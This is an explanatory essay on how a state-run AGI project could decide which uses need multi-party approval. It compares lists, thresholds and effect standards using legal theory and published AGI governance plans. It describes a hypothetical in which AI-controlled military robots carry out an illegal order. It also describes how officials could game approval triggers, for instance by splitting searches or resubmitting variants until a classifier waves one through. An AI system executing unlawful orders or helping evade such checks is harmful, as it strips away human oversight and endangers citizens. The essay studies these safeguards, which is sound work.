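# Which uses of AGI should need multi-party approval: lists, thresholds and open standards

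## What an approval trigger is and why a state-run AGI project would need one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of human experts. A state that controlled such a system could govern, fight wars and monitor its citizens with far fewer people than it needs today, which would leave far fewer people in a position to object. One safeguard against misuse is multi-party approval, which requires several independent people or bodies to consent before the system is put to a particular use. Requiring approval for every use would halt the system, so the state also needs a trigger, a legal or technical test that determines which uses require approval. Drafters can write the trigger as a list of named uses, a numerical threshold or a general description of consequences.

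### The check that obedient AI removes

Leaders who want something unlawful done have always needed other people to do it, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from this dependence. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers often refuse to join coups, and officials sometimes refuse instructions they think wrong, as the US attorney general did in 1973 when President Nixon ordered him to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says they probably prevented something worse.

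An AI system that simply obeys its commander offers no such resistance, and a state could end up with such a system even if nobody is planning a coup. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues sketch, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but, in the rush to deploy, never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots then carry out an illegal order. Forethought adds that replacing bureaucrats with AI would also remove a less dramatic check, because large bureaucracies are slow and their slowness limits how much of what a leader wants gets carried out.

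One partial solution is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and both publications recommend work on this. But refusal matters most during a constitutional crisis, when what the law requires is most in dispute. An AI system also tends to know less about its circumstances than a soldier on the scene would, and its operators can feed it false reports.

Multi-party approval brings people back into the process at a different point. An AI system still fires the weapon or drafts the decree, but it has no authority to do so without the approvers' consent. Davidson and colleagues suggest that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons take effect only after several people approve, with more approvers for larger changes in strategic objectives and perhaps a court able to veto unlawful orders. This check is weaker than the one it replaces, because an army contains thousands of people who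 might refuse an order, while an approval panel might have only five members, whom a determined leader can threaten or replace with loyalists. A leader might also try to abolish the panel. Davidson and colleagues concede that someone seizing power could remove some of their safeguards, but they expect other powerful actors to resist losing a share in decisions, and they think many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when little stands in their way.

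A more important difference here is that refusal by soldiers and officials never needed a trigger. People had to carry out every order, so they could refuse any order, including one that no lawmaker had thought to forbid. Multi-party approval applies only to the uses that its drafters chose to cover.

A state could keep some of the older arrangement. Davidson and colleagues also describe a military in which junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. This check works without an approval trigger. An equivalent is harder to see for intelligence analysis or political strategy, where one office could direct a very large number of AI systems without help from subordinates.

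### Why nobody could approve every request

A state-run AGI project would handle too many requests for several parties to approve each one. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If AI systems become as efficient as brains, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each working at human speed around the clock.

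At the low figure of a million copies, if each copy made one request an hour that could conceivably matter, there would be 24 million requests a day. If an approver spent ten minutes on each, reading them once would occupy 500,000 people working eight-hour days. Requiring three signatures would take 1.5 million people, and at the top of the range it would take more people than there are on earth. These assumptions are crude, but no plausible adjustment to them would make universal approval practical.

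*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the same difficulty in AI research. If automated researchers made development 30 times faster, keeping up could take 30 times as many hours of human review, or more. The paper proposes a hard limit on the speed-up. Using AI reviewers would save those hours, but it would bring back the original worry about whom the reviewers obey. AI systems from rival developers could monitor one another, but a state with a single AGI project may have no rival system of similar ability.

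A less burdensome method is to log everything and review the logs afterwards. Davidson and colleagues favour this for much ordinary use, but note that later review helps significantly only where a misuser needs many bad responses from the system. In a military setting, one bad response may be enough for catastrophe. This suggests a rough rule of using logging for most requests and requiring prior approval for those that would cause harm before anyone reviewed the logs.

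In legal terms, a trigger is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that it does. An under-inclusive trigger lets dangerous uses through directly. An over-inclusive one slows legitimate work, and Davidson and colleagues note that burdensome rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Over time, the delays give the leader a respectable argument for scrapping the whole procedure.

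### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger must specify five things: the unit to be judged, the test, who applies the test, when they apply it, and what happens when the answer is unclear. If the drafters leave one of these out, whoever operates the system will decide it.

Approval can apply to a single request, a project made up of related requests, or a deployment, meaning the release of a system into an institution or for a purpose. Judging single requests is precise but misses misuse that builds up across many of them. Davidson and colleagues warn that some coup-related misuse differs only in degree from legal activities such as lobbying, and that some patterns of misuse may show only over many sessions. An official could map the opposition by asking for one name at a time. Approving whole deployments avoids this problem and requires few decisions, but a single approval then covers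 everything the system later does. Approving projects is a middle option, but it creates a new dispute over where one project ends and the next begins.

The three families of trigger differ in the test they use. A list trigger applies when a use falls within a named category, such as domestic surveillance. A scale threshold applies when a measured quantity passes a set number, such as when a project involves the records of more than a million people. An effect standard requires a general judgement about consequences, such as whether a use would have a "significant political effect". Legal theorists would call the first two "rules", because most of their content is settled before anyone acts. They would call the third a "standard", because most of its content is settled when someone applies it to a case.

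Suppose an interior ministry wants an AGI system to find benefit fraud by matching tax records against phone locations. Under the list, people would argue about whether fraud detection counts as surveillance. Under the threshold, someone would count the records, and the ministry would have a reason to search one province at a time to stay below the limit. Under the effect standard, someone would have to guess what the ministry will do with the results.

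A draft can easily leave out who decides whether a request meets the trigger. This decision, called classification, comes before any vote on the merits, and whoever makes it can defeat the safeguard without voting. Davidson and colleagues consider a closely related problem, how an AI system should interpret its own rules when they are ambiguous, and find trouble with each answer. If the system follows the intentions of the person who wrote the rules, that person gains power that nobody else can see in the text. If it defers fully to an interpreting committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Their firmest advice is to spend a great deal of effort and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) on finding edge cases in advance, including absurd ones, and to test both the rules and the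 models against them. Doing the same for a trigger would leave fewer ambiguous requests, but someone would still have to be chosen to classify those that remain.

The timing of approval matters because uses change afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before training starts, after the main training phase, before the project uses the model internally, and at "permission expansion points", when the model is about to gain access to further systems, data or computing resources. The last checkpoint is the most useful for a trigger on uses, since a harmless tool can become dangerous once it is connected to a new database.

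Davidson and colleagues offer two defaults for cases where it is unclear whether AI research would serve good or bad ends. The system could go ahead and keep a log, which reviewers later check against the person's official duties, or it could decline to help until several people sign off. If the system misclassifies a request, the first default leaves a record of something already done, while the second causes a delay. Which is worse depends on whether the use can be undone, so one default seems unlikely to suit every use.

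### What published plans submit to joint consent

Several plans for governing AGI already contain parts of an approval trigger. Davidson and colleagues include an appendix of candidate rules for legitimate use, though they say they are significantly uncertain about them. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a single project under the US government, with binding powers given to a civilian-led board of technical experts created by Congress. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a coalition of mostly democratic countries modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, and includes a draft treaty in an appendix.

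The most common form of approval trigger is a list of named uses. Davidson and colleagues propose that orders to military AI systems should pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or win the approval of several senior ones. They also suggest that access to models without safety guardrails could require permission from more than one party. Forethought likewise lists multi-party authorisation among the ideas worth developing for autonomous weapons, which in the United States are governed by a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any point. For weapons development, the trigger proposed by Davidson and colleagues also depends on a judgement about capability. They want substantial oversight by both the legislature and the executive, but only once the AI involved becomes "powerful enough", and they extend this oversight to any factory that could quickly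 and discreetly switch from civilian robots to weapons. They do not say whether the overseers could stop a programme or only watch it, so the oversight may not amount to a requirement for consent.

The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan also works from a list. It decides which of a series of pre-specified research applications an internally deployed model may be used for. Consequential and possibly irreversible decisions, such as the first internal deployment of a new model, would require a supermajority. The list is deliberately limited to technical safety, and the government's strategic uses of AI are kept outside the board's remit as far as possible, partly to stop the board from becoming too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two cannot be cleanly separated. For example, a board could check whether a forecasting model makes things up, but whether it is wise to rely on the model's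 forecasts also depends on how adversaries would react to them. The paper treats the risk of concentrated power as beyond its scope, so this board would not review most of the uses that most worry Davidson and colleagues.

The longest list is in Forethought's draft treaty. Its "major decisions", which need two thirds of the vote, include which company builds the system, what constraints apply to the document describing how the system should behave, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Everything else passes by simple majority, which the United States can reach alone because votes follow equity and it holds 52 per cent. The list covers when to deploy a model but not how to use it afterwards. It also doesn't cover how to classify decisions, so the United States would seem able to settle any dispute over whether a decision counts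 as major.

Even the two-thirds rule could let the United States pass major decisions alone. Companies and individuals may buy into a 23 per cent block of equity, but only countries vote. If private buyers took the whole block and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 parts, or 67.5 per cent. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which would close this gap, but the draft treaty omits this condition. If it proves technically feasible, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take two thirds of the founders. This would require multi-party approval for access to the model, but not for any particular use of it.

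The same treaty sets the only numerical scale threshold in these plans. Member countries need the international body's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and the body can change the figure as algorithms improve. The threshold applies to training, not to how the trained model is used. Hastings-Woodhouse also requires board approval for training at each new compute threshold but doesn't specify the thresholds. As precedents for when to run safety tests and report the results, the paper cites company frameworks with triggers at twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) and sixfold (Google DeepMind) increases in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson and colleagues come closer to a threshold on use. They suggest that AI research projects using large amounts of compute could need sign-off from more people, but they give no figures.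 None of the three plans makes approval depend on the number of people affected or the money involved.

Effect standards appear where the stakes are most political. Davidson and colleagues would confine government AI to legitimate state functions, under the oversight of several stakeholders, and bar it from serving partisan interests or consolidating the power of ruling officials. They frame this as a prohibition, but like an approval trigger it requires classifying uses, which is very hard here. A government that uses AGI to halve hospital waiting times in an election year is performing a legitimate state function and also improving its chances of staying in office. Another of their rules is that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. This resembles a numerical threshold, but applying it requires predicting how much would be enough, and they observe that a few battalions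 have sometimes sufficed. The broadest wording is in a footnote on centralised projects, which says that "especially high-stakes decisions" could require approval from several senior people or from the legislature, but does not define high stakes. In a later policy paper, Forethought still lists a template for distributing power within a government-led project as something it would like somebody to write.

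AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in 2026, relies on other checks. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its call for a "verified slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that it would restrain the powerful by publishing the logs of the data centres that train models and by spreading comparable AI across many companies and countries. Customers of the separate data centres that run finished models would keep their privacy, so outsiders would see in detail how developers train a system but much less of what its users ask it to do.

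A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no detail on how governments would permit or prohibit specific uses of compute. It quotes an episode in which Chinese regulators accept a new training method and American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout. In general, a practice becomes illegal everywhere if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Of the three families, this is nearest to an effect standard, with bargaining power deciding how each practice is classified. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and chose to let nations handle matters case by case, which they still thought was a significant improvement on the status quo. The author added that the critic was welcome to propose something better.

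## Rules and standards in legal theory

Much of the economic work on the choice between rules and standards builds on Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes the two only by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. His encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses pollution as an example. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid releases of "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, which substances those are.

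### When a rule pays for itself

A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the substances and set safe levels before publishing the list. Under a standard, every court has to do some of that work for its own case, and so does every firm working out what it may pour down the drain. The rule is cheaper overall when F < n × s, where F is the extra drafting cost, s is the saving each time someone applies the law, and n is the number of times it is applied.

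Suppose a detailed rule on which AGI searches of government databases need approval takes 400 hours longer to draft than a one-line standard. Classifying a request takes one hour under the rule and six under the standard. The rule saves five hours per request, so it makes up for the extra drafting time after 80 requests. If only 30 requests arise, the standard takes 250 fewer hours in total, but if 1,000 arise, the rule takes 4,600 fewer.

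A rule can also save time for the people who make requests. Suppose that for each request that reaches a classifier, officials consider nine others and decide on their own that these need no approval, and that the rule saves them half an hour on each of the nine. The saving per classified case rises to nine and a half hours, and the break-even point falls to 43 cases. For this reason, Kaplow warns against judging how common an activity is by the number of reported disputes, since a clear rule may guide many people who never come before a tribunal. But if AI progress forces drafters to redo the whole rule every year, the rule breaks even only if the 80 cases arrive within the year. Kaplow accepts that the prospect of change makes rules less valuable, but notes that tax and environmental law consist largely of detailed rules that lawmakers revise often.

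At the request volumes estimated earlier, 80 cases would arrive in under a second, but n counts only the cases that a particular rule would settle, so total volume alone does not justify a rule. Kaplow recommends rules for activities that recur and standards where behaviour varies so much that any one scenario is rare. A rule on disposing of dry-cleaning fluids is worth writing because thousands of dry cleaners use the same ones, whereas a rule for a chemical that hardly anyone uses may never apply. In a state-run AGI project, requests to match tax records would come daily. A request to plan the suspension of a regional parliament might come once in a generation, in a form that nobody foresaw, and drafters who had spent 400 hours on a rule for it would probably have settled the wrong details. The model therefore supports rules for the routine bulk of requests and a standard for unusual ones,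 which include many of the uses that multi-party approval is meant to catch.

Kaplow also argues that people obey rules better because it is easier to find out what a rule requires. Under a vaguer law, some people give up harmless plans and others go ahead with harmful ones. He discusses a version of this problem in negligence law, where slightly more care can free a person from a large liability entirely. Uncertainty about where the line falls may therefore produce too much care, as when doctors order needless tests for fear of being sued, although extreme uncertainty can produce too little. Officials who faced penalties for failing to seek approval under a vague trigger would have a similar reason to send the panel almost everything, and the panel would soon be unable to read it all.

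The break-even formula counts hours but leaves out harm. Where one misclassified request could help someone seize power, saving five hours hardly matters. Kaplow's full model includes the harm that follows when people misjudge the law, but it requires many more estimates, and Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, doubts that any legislature could supply them. They include the cost of legal advice, the cost of enforcement, and the probability of an accident both when people know the law and when they do not. A legislature that commissioned studies thorough enough to provide all this would have learned enough to write the rule itself. If it considered a narrower study, it would first need another study to find out whether that one was worth its price, and so on without end. Posner observes that in practice legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law. People who write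 AGI plans do some of this too. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, cited company safety frameworks as precedents for compute triggers.

Posner's objection is strong against any claim that lawmakers find the optimum. It is weaker against the break-even test, which often needs only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Drafters don't need to commission a study to distinguish a use that will arise ten thousand times a year from one that will arise twice.

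### Complexity is a separate choice

In ordinary speech a "rule" is often something short and blunt, and a standard is something subtle. Kaplow separates these ideas. The timing of a law's content is one choice and the amount of detail is another, so drafters have four combinations available. Each of the following could govern searches of personal records:

| | Drafters settle the content in advance (rule) | A classifier settles the content for each request (standard) |
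|---|---|---|
| Simple | Approval for any search of more than a million people's records | Approval for any "intrusive" search, where the classifier looks only at how sensitive the data are |
| Complex | Forty pages of limits that vary with the agency, the type of record and the purpose | Approval for any search with a "significant political effect", where the classifier weighs purpose, timing, targets and safeguards |

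Tribunals have limited time to apply a standard, though people who praise standards for their subtlety tend to assume otherwise. Kaplow calls that assumption implausible, since nobody commissions many expert reports for a modest negligence claim. A tax code, which consists of rules, is far more sensitive to circumstances than a jury would be if it were simply asked what each person ought to pay. An approval panel with ten minutes for each request would likewise apply a complex standard as a simple one, whatever factors it was supposed to weigh.

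Complex rules are also less of a burden than their length suggests, because most people can ignore most of them. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which routes lorries may use to carry hazardous substances. Hauliers who carry such loads every week learn the rules well, while drivers who never carry them don't read the rules at all. The police and the intelligence services would likewise study a forty-page schedule on surveillance that the agriculture ministry would rarely read.

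The wording of a law does not show whether it is a rule or a standard. If everyone knows that a court will follow a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost exactly like a list of banned chemicals. Precedent also turns part of a standard into a rule each time a tribunal announces how it will decide future cases. An approval panel that published its classifications would gradually build a rulebook this way, whereas secret classifications would guide only the officials cleared to read them.

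Kaplow has reservations about leaving this work to precedent. People lack guidance until the right case arises, which sometimes takes decades, and that case provides only one data point when a study could have provided many. This supports the advice of Davidson and colleagues to search for edge cases before deploying the system. A panel that waited for real disputes would learn from uses that might already be hard to undo.

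### Fit, discretion and predictability

An old complaint about rules is that they fit their purposes badly. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner (1974) argue that a detailed rule will be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, because lawmakers have limited foresight and language is imprecise. They weigh these losses against the benefits of specificity, which include cheaper litigation and better guidance.

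Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains that rules are generalisations, so even careful drafting cannot entirely stop them from covering cases they shouldn't and missing cases they should. For example, a restaurant that wants its diners left in peace might ban dogs, but the ban would exclude a placid guide dog and admit a man who shouts. Suppose the owner tells the doorman to set the ban aside whenever it fails to serve its purpose. The doorman is then judging who will annoy the diners, and the ban itself no longer constrains his decision. Similarly, if a classifier may exempt any listed AGI use that looks harmless from multi-party approval, the list becomes a standard with examples.

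Kaplow separates detail from timing, which weakens the usual form of this complaint, because a complex rule can fit its purpose better than a standard applied in a hurry. But detail does not help with cases the drafters did not imagine, and a state using AGI would meet many of them.

Schauer also sees rules as a way to allocate power. A rule moves decisions from the person who applies it to the person who wrote it, often years earlier. This is an unwanted side effect in many areas of law, but it is a major reason to use a rule as an approval trigger, because the drafters want to bind later officials whom they have no reason to trust.

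Duncan Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, draws mainly on contract law and is more suspicious of the debate itself. Rules restrain arbitrary officials and tell people where they stand, but the same certainty lets someone with bad intentions go as far as the rule allows. Standards such as "good faith" refer directly to the law's purpose and give officials more freedom. Kennedy argues that people's preferences between the two reflect a deeper conflict, in which rules go with an individualist view of what people owe one another and standards with a more altruistic one. If something similar holds here, comparing the hours needed to draft each is unlikely to end an argument over AGI triggers, because people who trust the government and people who fear it will want different parts of the law to be vague.

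Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) adds that rules can lead officials to exercise discretion covertly. When a rule produces results they find absurd, officials often evade it quietly, as prosecutors do when they choose a lesser charge to avoid a mandatory sentence. An over-inclusive list of AGI uses would tempt officials to relabel their requests, making the record less accurate than it would be under a standard that openly allowed discretion. Sunstein also argues that rules embolden officials who face pressure. If the president's office calls the official classifying a request, that official can more easily reply that the request covers two million people and the limit is one million than defend a personal judgement that its political effect is significant.

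In most legal writing, predictability matters because citizens need to know in advance what the law forbids so that they can avoid punishment, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague for this. Here, a ministry that is unsure whether it needs approval can ask, and may lose only a few days. Outsiders gain most from a clear trigger. A court or a legislative committee could check from the logs whether a search passed a million records, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether the person who judged that the search had no "significant political effect" was being honest.

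### When the regulated party knows more

Kaplow treats compliance costs as public information. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) drop that assumption in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. In their main example, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital because safer banks benefit everyone else, but only the banks know what holding it would cost them. The regulator must set one requirement for all banks.

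To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that requiring a bank to hold more capital benefits everyone else by 5 and costs the bank 2 if it is a low-cost bank or 8 if it is a high-cost one. The requirement then produces a net gain of 3 for a low-cost bank and a net loss of 3 for a high-cost one. A regulator that uses a rule must decide from its prior beliefs, so it should impose the requirement if it thinks low costs are more likely than high ones. A regulator that uses a standard tells banks to "take due care", watches what they do, and then sets the requirement. If there are many small banks, the regulator can roughly infer from their choices how costs vary across the industry, and no single bank can sway the result.

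A single large bank can act more strategically. Suppose the regulator is 80 per cent sure that this bank's costs are low. A rule requiring more capital would be worth 1.8 on average (0.8 × 3 minus 0.2 × 3). Under a standard, the bank can hold little capital and wait. If raising capital late costs 6 instead of 2, enforcement would cost more than the benefit of 5, so the regulator lets the bank off. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a regulator in this position does better to set a rule at the outset. They still see a case for standards when the regulator is very uncertain and late adjustment is cheap, because it may then learn enough from watching the bank to make some manipulation worth tolerating.

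A state-run AGI project looks more like the case of the single large bank. A handful of ministries and agencies would make most of the important requests, and each would know that the panel's judgement depended partly on what it did beforehand. An approval requirement stops a ministry from using the system early, but the ministry could still merge the databases, sign the contracts and dismiss the staff who used to do the work by hand before applying. Refusal would then mean unpaid pensions, and a panel applying a standard like "significant political effect" could persuade itself that the effect was small. A rule that required approval before the merger would make it harder for the ministry to put the panel in this position.

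But the model probably overstates the advantages of rules, because Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement and leave out the ways people avoid rules, such as the interior ministry searching one province at a time. Kaplow notes that in tax law a more specific rule may help evaders, and that some uncertainty can then be useful.

The model also assumes that the regulator can observe and verify what each bank does, whereas an approval panel mostly sees a description that the requester wrote. Kaplow argues that self-reporting, on which much of tax law relies, is efficient where people can know their own affairs far more easily than the government could, but that more precise laws lead some people to gather information only to work out how best to report what they have done. A ministry facing a list trigger would learn which words keep its project out of the named categories, and under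 an effect standard it would supply the forecast on which the panel relied. The best protection is probably to make the trigger depend, where possible, on facts that the AGI system records for itself, such as which databases a project opened. This favours some rules over others, because a rule based on the stated purpose of a search relies on the ministry's word as much as a standard does.

### Deciding before the act

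A jury in a negligence trial knows how fast the driver was going, how wet the road was and who got hurt. Someone who classifies an AGI request before the system acts does not know the outcome, so a standard loses part of its usual advantage. Kaplow's 1997 entry briefly discusses this problem for licences, injunctions and other decisions about future conduct. In these cases, the difference between giving a law its content early and giving it late "may be moot", because someone decides before the conduct either way. Lawmakers can still save effort by deciding a question once for a whole class of cases rather than separately in each, so the break-even calculation still applies. Kaplow also expects accurate decisions to be worth more in this setting, since a refusal controls the activity directly, while a fine influences it only through people's expectations.

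The standard also keeps some of its informational advantage. A classifier working in 2032 would know what the system could do by then, which databases it could reach and whether an election was six weeks away, none of which someone drafting a list in 2028 would have known. Standards about consequences lose the most of this advantage. In negligence cases, courts mainly decide whether a person behaved reasonably given what they could have known at the time, and a panel can decide much the same question in advance. But to decide whether a use will have a significant political effect, the panel has to make a forecast, and the requester usually has the best information for making it.

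Whether classification comes before use depends on how requests reach the classifier. It does if the AGI system holds every request until a person or program has checked it against the trigger. But if officials decide for themselves whether to apply for approval, and auditors read the logs later, the officials are in much the same position as a driver. They have to guess what the trigger means and may suffer for guessing wrong. Kaplow's original argument then applies in full, including his claim that rules guide behaviour better. The auditors would have hindsight, but they would be too late to prevent the use. Since no panel could read every request, a state would have to rely on officials' own judgement, automatic screening, or both.

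### Rules that a machine writes for each case

Automatic screening could make the choice between rules and standards disappear, as Casey and Niblett (2017) predict in *The Death of Rules and Standards*. Legislators would set a broad goal, and machines would use predictions to translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands. A person facing a legal choice would receive the one command that fitted the situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. For example, a speed limit sets the same number for every driver, and a standard requires each to drive reasonably, while a micro-directive might require a particular driver to stay below 43 miles an hour on a particular wet evening.

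The legislature might require approval for any use with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result of a national election. A model would estimate that chance for each request and determine within seconds whether the use needs approval. If machine classification reduces what a rule saves from five hours per case to five seconds, the 400 hours of drafting in the earlier example break even only after 288,000 cases. But machines would also reduce the drafting time. Casey and Niblett argue that once writing and applying a law both take almost no work, comparing the work involved gives no reason to prefer rules or standards.

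In a lecture that the Becker Friedman Institute summarised, Casey also argued that the distinction lacks a coherent unifying principle, and that changes in lawmaking technology are making this more evident. Kaplow's definition by timing seems to provide such a principle, and timing would still matter under micro-directives. Someone has to choose the goal and the one-in-a-thousand figure in advance, and someone has to decide whether shorter hospital waiting times count as changing a result. These are the hard questions in an effect standard, and under Casey and Niblett's scheme the people who build and train the model could end up answering many of them.

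Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same technology, arguing that computation should encourage the use of standards, which can evolve as courts meet new facts. Its reasoning is that the main weakness of standards is uncertainty about how courts will apply them, which better legal search and prediction reduce. Under an approval scheme on these lines, officials could consult a model that predicted how the panel would classify a request, and the panel would still decide. The gain in speed would be smaller, but a person could still explain the result and answer for it.

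In *The Death of Law*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) reply directly to Casey and Niblett. They admit that general rules are always somewhat arbitrary, because lawmakers could have drawn the line elsewhere and officials may apply it capriciously. But an official who applies a general rule can point to something beyond their own say-so. They argue that government by machine-generated commands would replace law with "technological management". They accept computational tools only where these respect two principles. Private agency requires the state to treat people as able to decide and act for themselves. Public agency requires officials and institutions to make reasoned decisions for which the community can hold them responsible.

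Private agency matters little for an approval trigger, because a ministry has no personal life to run as a citizen does. Public agency matters directly, because multi-party approval exists so that identifiable people take responsibility for dangerous uses of AGI. If a model selects which uses the approval panel sees, and nobody can explain its selections, the panel's members have lost much of that responsibility before they meet.

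Prediction works best with many similar past cases, but Kaplow reserves standards for rare and varied conduct. A model could learn from millions of examples which record searches lead to complaints. It would have few examples of AI-assisted seizures of power, so its confidence about an unprecedented request would deserve little trust. Requesters could also exploit a fast and consistent classifier. A ministry with its own AI systems might submit thousands of versions of the same project in an afternoon until one was classified as not needing approval. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would sending the panel every draft whenever one of them had triggered the approval requirement.

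## Lists of named uses

Published plans for AGI rely mostly on lists, and legislators have already used them for AI, for instance in the EU's AI Act. Writing a list is harder than it looks. Names such as "domestic surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" identify things that people fear, but officials can decide few real cases from a name alone, so drafters have to turn each name into an entry that an official can apply to a request.

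### Writing an entry

Whether an entry for "domestic surveillance" covers the interior ministry's search for benefit fraud in tax records and phone locations depends on how the drafters define the activity, the actor, the target and the type of system. Surveillance could mean collecting data, buying it, searching it or drawing conclusions from it, and the ministry may only be searching records that the state already holds. If the entry covers only the security services, the ministry can go ahead without approval, and if it covers only public bodies, the ministry can hire a contractor. The target might be citizens, residents or anyone in the country. An entry that covered all software would include the databases that tax offices have used for decades.

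The entry also needs exceptions. Police who have a court's permission to look for one named suspect probably don't need approval from a second panel. A finished entry might require approval when "a public body, or anyone working for one, uses a general-purpose AI system to search or combine records about people in the country, including purchased records, unless a court has authorised a search for a named person". This would cover the fraud search, but also a health ministry's use of patient records to study waiting times. The drafters would then need another exception, and a dishonest official could use it by describing a search for dissidents' medical histories as a study of waiting times.

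The drafters also need a procedure for changing the list. They must decide who can propose an entry, who has to agree, and whether a new kind of use may go ahead in the meantime.

### The Pentagon's list of autonomous weapons

The US military has had a list of this kind since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

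The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review and leaves some military technology out altogether. Its definitions give fairly definite answers for the following invented examples:

| Proposed system | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile that an operator launches at one particular aircraft | No | A person chose the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous |
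| A drone that hunts for any tank of a given model | Yes | A model of tank is a general class, so nobody has chosen a specific target |
| A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship while an operator supervises | No | Exemption for local defence against equipment |
| The same gun, set to choose and fire on the attackers themselves | Yes | The exemption does not extend to human targets |
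| Software that ranks a thousand targets for an officer to choose from | No | The officer still selects the targets |
| An AI system that breaks into an enemy's power grid | No | The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities |

None of the AGI plans defines its categories this precisely. The directive also covers how to decide whether a case falls within its rules, which is mostly missing from those plans. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and a working group will advise a military service that is unsure. The service developing the weapon still makes the initial decision on whether to submit it.

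Some of the wording works as a standard. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. The reviewers must also verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest essay by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, objects that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is "appropriate". The approvers also all answer to the secretary of defense, so the review is not approval by independent parties.

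It is unclear how much effect this list has had. In 2019, seven years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the officials who would otherwise conduct it, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the directive's significant loopholes. A more favourable possibility is that developers avoided designs that would have needed review. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with all three explanations. Congress has since required an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which should help its committees distinguish between these explanations.

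### Congress as the approving body

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes moving approval from the executive to Congress. The US Senate confirms department heads, partly because it could never vet everyone who works under them. O'Keefe reasons that if a few AI systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, their design will matter at least as much as the choice of its head, so Congress should have a say in that design.

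O'Keefe proposes that Congress begin by naming "Protected Use Cases", areas of government where it wants extra oversight, and banning AI from them by default. He compares this to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. His candidates are criminal investigations, domestic intelligence-gathering and analysis, domestic military deployments, and prosecutions. He chose functions that could endanger the constitutional order and for which remedies after the fact are weak. For example, an AI system might combine purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to identify possible crimes, then obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real offences. A malicious government could use it only against its opponents, who would have great difficulty proving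 in court that prosecutors had singled them out.

Congress would approve two groups of systems in advance. One might be narrow AI, which O'Keefe thinks is unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale. This exemption follows from his concern about losing officials who might refuse an order, but it could leave a large gap, because a face-recognition system can pick protesters out of a crowd without replacing any civil servants. The other group is systems in testing and development, since an agency cannot describe a system to Congress until it has built it. O'Keefe warns that agencies will use "testing" to get round the ban unless drafters define the term carefully, which he considers manageable.

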